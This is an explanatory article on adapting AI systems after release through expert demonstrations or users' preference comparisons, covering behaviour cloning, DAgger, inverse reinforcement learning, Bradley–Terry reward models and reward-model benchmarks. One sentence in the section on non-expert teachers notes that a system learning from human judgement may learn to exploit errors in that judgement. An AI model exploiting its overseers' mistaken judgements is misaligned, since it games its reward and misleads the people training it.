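# Adapting AI systems after deployment with user preference comparisons or expert demonstrations

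## Adapting a system after release, and two ways people can teach it

Post-deployment adaptation means changing an AI system's behaviour after its release, for all its users or for one. For example, the owner of a home robot that can already carry a cup may want it to go slowly, keep the cup upright and stay clear of the laptop on the table. The manufacturer did not know about the laptop, so the robot has to learn this in the home. Someone skilled with the robot can guide its arm through the motion while it records the movement. This recording is a demonstration, an example of the wanted behaviour. Alternatively, the robot can carry the cup by two different routes, and the owner can pick the better one. This is a preference comparison, in which a person chooses the option they prefer from two or more that the system presents.

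Both methods work on a chatbot too. Suppose a tenant wants a letter to a landlord about broken heating. An expert can write a good letter for the chatbot to imitate, or the tenant can read two letters from the chatbot and choose between them. Choosing takes a minute at most and requires no writing skill or knowledge of housing law. But a tenant who doesn't know the law may choose the more persuasive letter even if it cites a rule that does not exist.

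### Policies, rewards and training

Both methods aim to change the system's policy, the part that maps a situation to an action. For the robot, the situation is roughly what its cameras and joint sensors register, and the action is the next small movement. For the chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the reply.

A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for better. Reinforcement learning uses those numbers to improve a policy by trial and error: the system acts, the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, defines the goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

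$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s₀ is the starting situation, sₜ the situation at step t, aₜ the action the policy chooses there, and R the reward function. 𝔼 is an average over chance, since the same motor command does not always have the same effect. The sum matters because an action can look good when the robot takes it but cause a spill three steps later.

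Writing R is the hard part. For the cup, somebody would have to decide how many degrees of tilt are worth a second of delay, and the owner has probably never thought about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying people's preferences. Nobody can write an exact formula for a good text answer either, so developers use people's choices as a stand-in, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

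With demonstrations, the system can avoid the difficulty by copying the example or by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what reward the demonstrator seemed to be pursuing. With comparisons, a neural network usually avoids it by learning a reward function, called a reward model, from many choices. The Bradley–Terry model usually links these choices to rewards. It assumes that a person is more likely to choose an option the more its reward exceeds that of the alternative.

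Adaptation starts from a system that has already been trained. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from a very large and general body of data. A language model at this stage learns only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later training, points out that the resulting model continues a text rather than answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, because quiz questions in its training data tend to come in lists. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It adjusts the model's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine what the model does. Developers do a lot of fine-tuning before release. Post-deployment adaptation uses many of the same tools later, after the system has been used in places and with people that its developers did not foresee.

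### What can change after release

The broadest option is to change the weights of the model that everyone shares. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, a 2025 paper, researchers put robots to work outside the laboratory and used the data they gathered to improve a foundation model, a large general model that serves as the base for many uses. They wanted to cover kinds of scenes that are poorly documented online, and so improve the model on related tasks as well as the robot's own. Such a change affects everyone who uses the new weights, including those who had no complaint about the old ones. It is also expensive and hard to justify for one owner's needs, since *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a study of robot policies, warns that updating all of a robot model's weights may affect abilities it acquired in pretraining.

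A developer can instead leave the shared weights alone and add something small for one user. *CueLearner* (2025) does this for robots. A person gives feedback on the robot's actions, and a separate module learns from that feedback to adjust each action the original policy proposes. The module does not depend on the policy's internal workings. The simplest equivalent for a chatbot is a setting, such as a stored instruction to keep answers short, which the software places before every conversation. The user can delete it to restore the old behaviour.

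Finally, a company can keep several models and change which one answers. When safety classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, an assistant from the company Anthropic, an earlier model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had first planned to alter a narrow set of queries without telling the user, but dropped the plan within 48 hours of a hostile reaction. The switch to Opus 4.8 is now always visible. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores much like Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers trigger, so the switch does affect the answers people get. This switch follows a safety rule, but a company could also use users' comparisons to decide which model answers.

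The people who adapt a system often did not build it. *FlowEval* (2026), which studies how much adaptation robot models need, describes most practitioners as starting from somebody else's model, with partial or no access to its pretraining data. Their own robot may have a different body, camera positions and command format. They do have a small set of demonstrations of the task they care about.

### Who teaches, and with what

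Experts, annotators and ordinary users can all give both demonstrations and comparisons, although it is easy to associate demonstrations with experts and comparisons with ordinary users. An expert has special skill in the task or with the machine. An annotator is someone a company pays to write or judge outputs under written guidelines. An ordinary user uses the system for their own purposes and is neither trained nor paid to teach it.

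Expert demonstration is the standard way to teach robots. In *FlowEval*, a demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations, states and actions that ends with the task completed. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely.

Experts can also teach by comparison. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour of human time. A demonstration would have been awkward, since people do not have that body. For their more standard tasks they used contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips one to two seconds long. The paper's term "non-expert" fits the contractors, but they were not ordinary users either, since they were paid to work under instructions and had no personal stake in how the simulated robot walked.

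Ordinary users can also teach a system by comparing its behaviors. Erdem Bıyık, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, worked on a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, he recounts that the system learned each wearer's preferred gait from both comparisons and ratings. Even with exact measurements of the gait, an engineer might not know whether it was comfortable.

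Users can also teach by demonstration if the method does not require them to control the robot remotely. HAND, another system from Bıyık's group, needs one video of a person doing the task by hand. It traces the path of the hand, searches earlier robot recordings for segments with similar movements and objects, and fine-tunes the robot's policy on the matches, changing only a small add-on to the weights. In real-world trials, the robot learned long tasks in under four minutes from a single hand demonstration, and such demonstrations were about five times faster to collect than teleoperated ones. However, the earlier recordings must already exist, so part of the work shifts to before the robot's release.

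Annotators have provided both demonstrations and comparisons within one project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, to help make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for a set of about 33,000. OpenAI openly said that the result mostly reflected the preferences of the contractors and its own researchers.

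A single act can provide both kinds of signal. When an operator takes over from a robot that is about to make a mistake, the correction is a short demonstration. *PreferenceFlow* also treats it as a comparison by regenerating what the robot would have done from the same starting point and counting the human's movement as the preferred option.

The distinction between signal and teacher matters when someone claims that one method beats the other. If expert demonstrations outperform users' choices, the cause may be the richer signal or the more skilful teacher, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which.

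### A short history

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and by the end of that decade other researchers had built systems that learned from scores given directly by a human trainer. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace the modern method to 2011, when groups led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Early versions dealt with small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts, using human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Researchers next applied it to language models, at first for tasks such as summarising text, and the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, became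 common around 2021 and 2022. Ouyang and colleagues then used it to make a general assistant, and their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Much training has since moved to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Human preferences are still used. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and some products now learn from their own users.

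### The case for teachers who are not experts

The reason to do without experts is clearest in robotics. Generalist robot models learn from very large collections of data (one of them, Octo, from hundreds of thousands of demonstrations) and still need more training for a particular job. In a summary of a talk he gave at an AI conference in 2025, Bıyık says this usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task, mostly teleoperated. A laboratory can collect that many, but a household with a new robot and a preference about cups cannot, and sending a trained operator to each home would cost more than most preferences are worth. Bıyık's figure describes common practice, not a measured minimum, and the "small set" of demonstrations in *FlowEval* suggests that some newer work needs fewer, though those are still mostly teleoperated.

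Users can compare options without controlling the robot at all, but each comparison provides very little information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a thousand choices convey at most 125 bytes, about the length of a text message. A ten-second demonstration on an arm with seven joints, at ten readings a second, contains 700 numbers. This arithmetic exaggerates the gap, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical and a recorded path does not show the reasons for it. An arm that swings wide of the laptop may be avoiding it, or may simply have had more room on that side. Still, the gap is large, and Bıyık himself concludes that teaching by comparison may take so many rounds that it becomes impractical for the people it was meant to help. His group therefore works on choosing better questions and on using more informative signals, such as spoken corrections and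 the user's own demonstrations.

The better measure for comparing the two methods is the total human effort each needs to reach a given standard, not how little effort a single answer takes. That total depends on how many answers the system needs and how well it picks its questions.

Quality is harder to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues list as one advantage of feedback that people can give it without being able to perform the task well. But they do need to notice the difference that matters, and some differences, like the invented rule in the tenant's letter, are easy to miss.

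Preference comparisons pose a safety problem because choosing between two motions ranks them without establishing that either is safe. An owner may prefer the quicker motion when both pass hot coffee over a child's head. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a care robot that injures someone because its reward function does not match what people want. Human feedback should in principle reduce that mismatch, since it is often closer to the real goal than a hand-written formula. They add that researchers disagree about how much it helps, partly because a system that learns from human judgement may also learn to exploit errors in that judgement.

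## Learning from expert demonstrations

The most direct use of a demonstration is to copy it. Suppose an expert guides the robot's arm through the cup-carrying motion while a computer stores, ten times a second, what the sensors register and how the arm moves next. Twenty recordings of ten seconds each give 2,000 pairs of a situation s and an action a. Training then adjusts the policy's weights, θ, to make the recorded actions likely in the recorded situations. It does so by lowering this loss:

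$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s under the policy. A pair adds 0.22 to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.8, and 1.6 if the probability is 0.2. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss. Afterwards the robot runs the policy without the expert. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that it turns learning a skill into ordinary prediction, with no reward function or trial and error.

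Supervised fine-tuning of a language model applies the same procedure to text. The situation is the tenant's request plus the part of the expert's letter written so far, and the action is the next token. A letter of 300 tokens therefore gives 300 training pairs, and the loss is again minus the sum of the log probabilities.

Copying an expert can teach a system to do things it would never have done by itself. If the chatbot always writes vague letters, a tenant comparing them can only choose the less vague one, but an expert can write a letter that cites the right law and sets a deadline. Training strongly raises the probability of unlikely expert actions, because an action to which the policy gives a probability of one in 10,000 adds 9.2 to the negative log-likelihood loss.

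A policy trained to imitate an expert also copies the expert's faults, and averaging demonstrations from experts who disagree can produce a bad movement. If half the demonstrations guide a robot to the left of a laptop and half to the right, a policy that predicts the average movement heads straight for the laptop. Many recent robot policies avoid this by representing several possible movements at once. A common type, the diffusion policy, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement, so it can produce either route.

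### Why copying errors build up

The recordings cover only the states the expert reached. Once the robot tips the cup further than the expert did, it has no example of how to level the cup. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes it further from the recorded states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bounds. Let ε be the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert would visit. Let T be the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The expected total cost J of the copying policy π can then exceed that of the expert π* by up to εT²:

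$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

The square arises because the policy makes about εT mistakes, and each can spoil up to T later steps.

With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and independent errors, a policy that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of completing all 100 steps without an error. The outcome of the other 63% of runs depends on whether the robot can recover. If the first mistake ruins every later step, more than a third of all steps go wrong on average. The bound is 100, which is the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing here.

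Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, brings the expert back. The robot runs its current policy, the expert states what they would have done in each state it reached, and the algorithm adds these answers to the dataset and retrains. After several rounds, the data include the learner's own mistakes and the way out of them. If ε now measures disagreement in the learner's own states, the bound becomes

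$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When an expert could put a mistake right at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. When nobody could, as with a dropped cup, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Foster and colleagues later proved that plain copying with the log loss above can also limit the performance gap to growth in proportion to T, rather than T squared, without further help from the expert. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a policy that uses the same weights at every step, and a model flexible enough to represent the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse relative to the expert.

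Robots may nevertheless face a worse problem than language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, such as forces, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible physical systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert well makes one of the two unstable. With discrete actions such as tokens, a policy can match the expert exactly, and errors grow much more slowly. The simulated walker also had continuous actions, so exponential growth is a worst case and does not affect every robot.

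No training algorithm can fix such a policy using only the expert's recordings, but a different kind of policy or different data can. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies did better in simulation, and better still when they chose and executed four or eight actions at a time (action chunking). They also proved that copying works well if the expert's recordings are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. Someone teaching a robot at home may therefore get better results from ten slightly different demonstrations than from ten perfect repetitions.

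### Inferring what the expert wanted

A copied motion is of little use once the owner moves the laptop. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reason for the motion, so that the robot can plan a new one. It starts with a family of reward functions R_w, in which the numbers w might set the importance of speed, tilt and distance from the laptop. It then needs an assumption about how people act. The usual one, which Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, describe as Boltzmann rationality, is that people make noisy choices but favour what is better:

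$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_w(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\beta R_w(\tau'))}$$

Here τ is the demonstrated trajectory, the sum runs over all the trajectories the expert could have chosen, and β measures how reliably the expert picks good ones. Suppose there are only two routes, and under some w the wide one scores 2 points higher. An expert with β = 1 takes the wide route 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 takes it only 55% of the time. The algorithm infers w from the demonstrations by assigning more probability to values that make them likely. It then looks for a policy that scores well under those values.

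Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. More seriously, a wide route around the laptop could reflect either a preference for avoiding the laptop or a dislike of sharp turns, and these two rewards lead to different behaviour once the furniture moves. Demonstrations in varied rooms can distinguish them, but more recordings of the same route in the same room may not.

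Language tasks have a similar ambiguity. As *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) puts it, a demonstrated proof or program "certifies one correct answer and says nothing about the others". A proof in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows how badly this can mislead a learner. In the proof, one question has 200 possible answers, and there are two candidate rules for which of them are correct. The first rule accepts 100 answers and the second 101, and the only answer they share is the one the expert always gives. A learner that assumes experts pick at random among correct answers will favour the first rule, because the expert's answer has a probability of 1/100 under it and 1/101 under the second. If the second rule is the true one, the learner then answers correctly only one time in 100. More demonstrations do not help, since the expert keeps giving the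 same answer. The learner fails because of its assumption about how the expert chooses, whereas repeating the expert's answer would have been right every time.

### How many demonstrations are enough

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies how the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many answers the system may give. The system learns from prompts with demonstrated answers and has a list of N possible reward functions, but isn't told which one is true. The learner must come within α of the demonstrator's average reward, and the demonstrator may be mediocre.

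In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/α² if the system gives one answer, and as 1/α if it may give two or more and only the best one counts. For α = 0.01, these terms are 10,000 and 100. They leave out constant factors, so they are not the actual numbers of demonstrations needed, but the gap is large.

Chakraborty and Ma use an example to explain why a system needs fewer demonstrations when it can give several answers. A prompt has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A system that gives one answer needs thousands of examples to detect which answer the demonstrator slightly favours, while a system that gives two can include both. Allowing k answers also reduces the part of the data requirement that depends on the number of candidate rewards, N, from log N to log N / log k. This second saving can disappear if the system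 has to do well under every candidate reward at once.

The slow 1/α² rate comes from imperfect demonstrators. When the demonstrator always gives a best answer, even a system that gives a single answer needs only about 1/α demonstrations, so expertise reduces the amount of data needed as well as improving its quality. Letting the system give several answers also reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but someone or something must then recognise the best answer. A program can do this for code that has tests, while the tenant would have to pick the best letter about the heating.

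### Corrections during operation

DAgger needs an expert to label the states the robot reaches by its own mistakes. People who work alongside a robot do something similar when they grab the arm or take over the controls. Their corrections show what to do in the states where the policy is failing, and no corrections are needed while the robot is doing well.

A model can learn from when a person makes a correction as well as from the corrected motion. Wang and colleagues found that the timing helped a model predict early where the person was moving the robot arm, but added little information about the task's finer requirements.

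Bıyık goes further and also uses the moments when nobody steps in. His group's model gives the probability of an intervention in state s as

$$p(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') - c\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here a is what the person would do, a′ is what they expect the robot to do, and Q is the total reward each action should lead to. c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the person's action is better by exactly c, the chance of an intervention is 50%. So when a person is present and doesn't intervene, the robot can take this as mild approval.

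People do not correct robots consistently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to each supervise a robot arm through 64 trials of placing coloured shapes in matching holes. The robot was set to succeed in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the others. People watching the weak robot failed to correct 11.3% of its failures, against 2.8% for the competent one. People watching the competent robot unnecessarily interrupted 9.8% of the trials where it would have succeeded, against 2.0% for the weak one. The researchers had predicted the opposite and suggest that people give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt. An algorithm that treats silence as approval would count about one in nine of the weak robot's failures as acceptable, even though a weak robot most needs teaching. The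 participants believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded, so an owner who is busy cooking dinner may well miss more failures.

The timing and quality of corrections raise further doubts. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, which a formula based only on the current state cannot capture. Their corrections were also further from the best action than human demonstrations were. Sometimes a person was following a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

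Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus to the reward for corrected actions, and keeps a separate estimate of value without the bonus so that the actions that made the corrections necessary do not gain from it. In a test on a two-armed robot putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL completed the task in 50% of 30 trials. The best alternative, which combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections, never completed it. On a pouring task, the success rates were 70% and 30%, over only ten trials. The corrections were poor examples to copy, but they helped by leading the robot to try things it would not have tried alone.

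*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) points out that a person who decides when to step in must monitor the robot continuously, and proposes that the robot instead ask for help when a state looks unfamiliar or risky. It measures the burden on the supervisor as the effort of switching attention plus the time spent in control. If the robot never asks for help, the time spent watching it adds to this burden. One person may also have to watch several robots. *Attune* (2026), which describes a tool for recording where such operators look and why, found that their patterns of attention vary.

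### What makes demonstrations hard to give

A person demonstrating a task with a robot arm has to coordinate the arm's position, orientation and gripper, often using a device that doesn't resemble the arm. The simplest approach is kinesthetic teaching, in which the person pushes the arm through the motion by hand. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens et al., 2026) compared kinesthetic teaching with using a joystick and with hand gestures tracked by a sensor. Eight people, most new to at least one method, gave 168 demonstrations. The robot then replayed each one, usually at least three times.

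| Task | Measure | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | Successful replays | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| | Length of demonstration | 17 s | 26 s | 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | Successful replays | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| | Length of demonstration | 20 s | 39 s | 42 s |
| Wrap a cable | Successful replays | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| | Length of demonstration | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |

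The joystick did best on the peg task, which mostly needed a straight movement down. It became slow when people also had to turn the gripper, because they had to break one motion into separate shifts and rotations and remember which button did what. They rated its mental demand at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.7 for guiding by hand. Even when people guided by hand, more than four in ten replays of the cable task failed. The replays took place in the same conditions as the demonstration, so these figures measure whether a recording was usable, not whether a policy could learn from it.

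Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, trained policies from demonstrations and compared guiding a robot by hand with controlling it remotely, using either a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse (a desktop device for steering in three dimensions). Their 12 participants, half of them experts in training robots, needed less practice to feel confident with hand guiding and found it less frustrating. But it was also the most physically tiring method, and most participants would have chosen remote control to collect a large dataset.

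The policies learned from 100 demonstrations per method and task, all given by one practised person. Guiding the arm by hand produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did poorly on pressing a sanitiser pump because the recording contained the arm's positions but not the force of the push. Mixing hand-guided and virtual-reality demonstrations raised success on the glass from 70% to 75%, which is one extra success in 20 trials. The results provide little evidence about how well novices teach. Li and colleagues also left the six novices' recordings out of their analysis of data quality because the recordings were so noisy and varied.

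People in both studies could concentrate on the robot, but in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), sixteen people had to respond to spoken alerts while moving rocks with a simulated arm in virtual reality. When they used a joystick, the alerts slowed them by 12% to 20% if they could put the rock anywhere on a platform, and by 3% to 12% if they had to hit a small target. They were controlling the arm rather than teaching it, but someone demonstrating a task while watching a child or a pan would also have to divide their attention.

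He and colleagues also tried a system in which the person looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm it, and the robot handled the movement. Because people no longer had to steer, the average time per rock fell from 48 seconds to 18, although the success rate for precise placement also fell, from 94% to 88%. A recording of a session would show which rock the person wanted, but would contain no human movement for a robot to copy.

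## How choices between options become a reward model

When an owner picks the better of two cup-carrying routes, the robot receives only the answer "A" or "B". It usually interprets this answer with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### From rewards to choices

Suppose route A is slow and keeps the cup level, while route B is quick and tilts it. The owner's rewards for them are r_A and r_B, which the robot cannot see. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the owner chooses A is

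$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations with β set to 1 and only two trajectories to choose from. If the rewards are equal, the owner chooses A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the owner chooses A 1/(1 + 0.37) = 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The owner therefore sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when the two routes are about equally good.

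The older Thurstone model gives a similar curve. It adds a separate, normally distributed random error to each reward and assumes that the person picks the option with the higher total. Bıyık describes both models as common choices. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.15, people again choose an option with a reward lead of 1 73% of the time. The models differ more when one option is far better. At a lead of 5, people choose the worse option about once in 150 times under Bradley–Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone. One accidental choice can therefore mislead a robot more if it uses the Thurstone model.

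### What one answer teaches

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses: the owner cares mostly about spills, or mostly about speed. If spills matter most, the owner should choose A with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.39. If speed matters most, the probability is 0.3, because A trails by 0.85. The robot starts out undecided, and the owner chooses A. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{spills} \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.73$$

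A second, independent choice of A raises this probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. If the owner had chosen B the second time, it would have dropped to 0.43. Independence matters because an owner who sees the same two routes again may repeat the earlier answer, and the robot would be wrong to count that answer twice.

Bıyık's algorithms apply the same rule to a range of possible reward weights. They multiply the starting belief in each set of weights by the probability of all the answers so far under those weights. The starting belief can come from an expert's demonstrations, so the comparisons are needed only to resolve what the demonstrations left uncertain.

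Most answers provide less than the maximum of one bit of information. In this example, the answer reduces the robot's uncertainty about the two hypotheses by an average of 0.19 bits, because either kind of owner will sometimes choose the route they like less. The robot can learn more if it asks more informative questions or if users can give more informative answers. Bıyık's group found that an "about equal" option made teaching easier and more efficient, and then built an interface where users can also indicate how much more they like one option.

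### Training a neural network on many choices

The reward model for text is a neural network, because nobody can list all the hypotheses about what makes a good letter to a landlord. Each record in its training data contains a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. An annotator who ranks four answers produces six such pairs. One public training set, the Tulu 3 preference mixture, has about 273,000 pairs.

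The network usually starts as a language model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe the usual change: developers remove the final step, which turns the model's output into probabilities for the next token, and add a small layer that outputs a single number. The network then reads the prompt and a complete answer, and the number is its reward. For each record, it scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and training lowers this loss:

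$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

Suppose the tenant chooses letter A, but the network scores it 0.4 and letter B 1.4. The gap is −1, so the network gives the tenant's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to raise A's score and lower B's. The strength of this push is one minus the probability of the tenant's choice, or 0.73 here. Once A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 and the push is 0.27. At a lead of 3, the push is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the network gets wrong, including any where the tenant clicked the wrong letter.

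*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The network makes the method more powerful because the network can score letters that nobody has compared. If tenants tend to choose letters that set a deadline, the network can learn to score a new letter higher when it sets one.

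For robots, the reward model usually scores each step of a movement, and the total replaces r. *Preference Comparisons*, a documentation page from imitation, describes an open-source version of this method in which clips are 100 steps long by default. The choices in this version come from a program that knows the true reward and follows the Bradley–Terry model. These simulated choices are useful for checking an algorithm, but they cannot show whether people follow that model.

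### How accurate reward models are

To test a reward model, developers set aside some pairs before training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing would get about 50%. A perfect score may be impossible because people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites about 63% agreement between annotators on a well-known dataset from Anthropic. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, about three-quarters of people would agree with the majority on each one, so even the best possible reward model would match a randomly chosen annotator only about 75% of the time.

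Accuracy also ignores how much higher one option scores than the other. A developer who needs the probabilities should check calibration. If the model is calibrated, people choose A in about 73% of the pairs where it predicts a 73% chance of that choice. Even a calibrated model doesn't give the probability that a particular letter is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before using reward scores for decisions such as blocking unsafe answers.

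Public benchmarks let researchers compare reward models on the same questions. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), contained prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by pairing each correct answer with three wrong ones in most categories, so guessing scores 25%. It mostly used new questions from real users, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

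The same Skywork model did much worse on long research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that it picked the better of two reports only 68% of the time, although this was the best result for any model that outputs a single reward score. GPT-4.1, a general language model asked to compare the reports, got 92%. When the task was to pick the best of three, GPT-4.1 fell to 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 91%. The benchmark may favour language models as judges, because its correct answers came from two other language models that graded the reports against detailed criteria. People then removed cases where they completely disagreed.

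Models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer do better. In *OSReward* (2026), the best one, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just under the 90% that the paper calls a common working standard for training. Predicting what an individual user wants is harder. No model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) exceeded 76% in any of three subject areas, and in one family of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter one in all three. For someone adapting a chatbot to one tenant, these scores are more relevant than the 84% on RewardBench 2, where most questions have a right answer that does not depend on the user.

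A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will be useful. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks, but were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Across 17 training experiments, reward models that scored anywhere from 50% to 68% produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, researchers still do not understand this relationship well.

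### What comparisons cannot identify

Some facts about what a user wants can't be learned from any number of choices, such as where zero lies on the reward scale. If letter A is worth 10 and letter B is worth 9, the tenant chooses A 73% of the time. The percentage is the same if they are worth −9 and −10, because the formula uses only the difference. We therefore can't tell from the tenant's choices whether either letter is good enough to send, which matters most when a bad option is dangerous.

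A chatbot's reward scores can have a different zero point for each prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. If a letter written for one prompt scores 3 and a poem written for another scores 2, the letter isn't necessarily better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists subtracting the average score as a common adjustment. This sets the average to zero but doesn't show which answers are acceptable.

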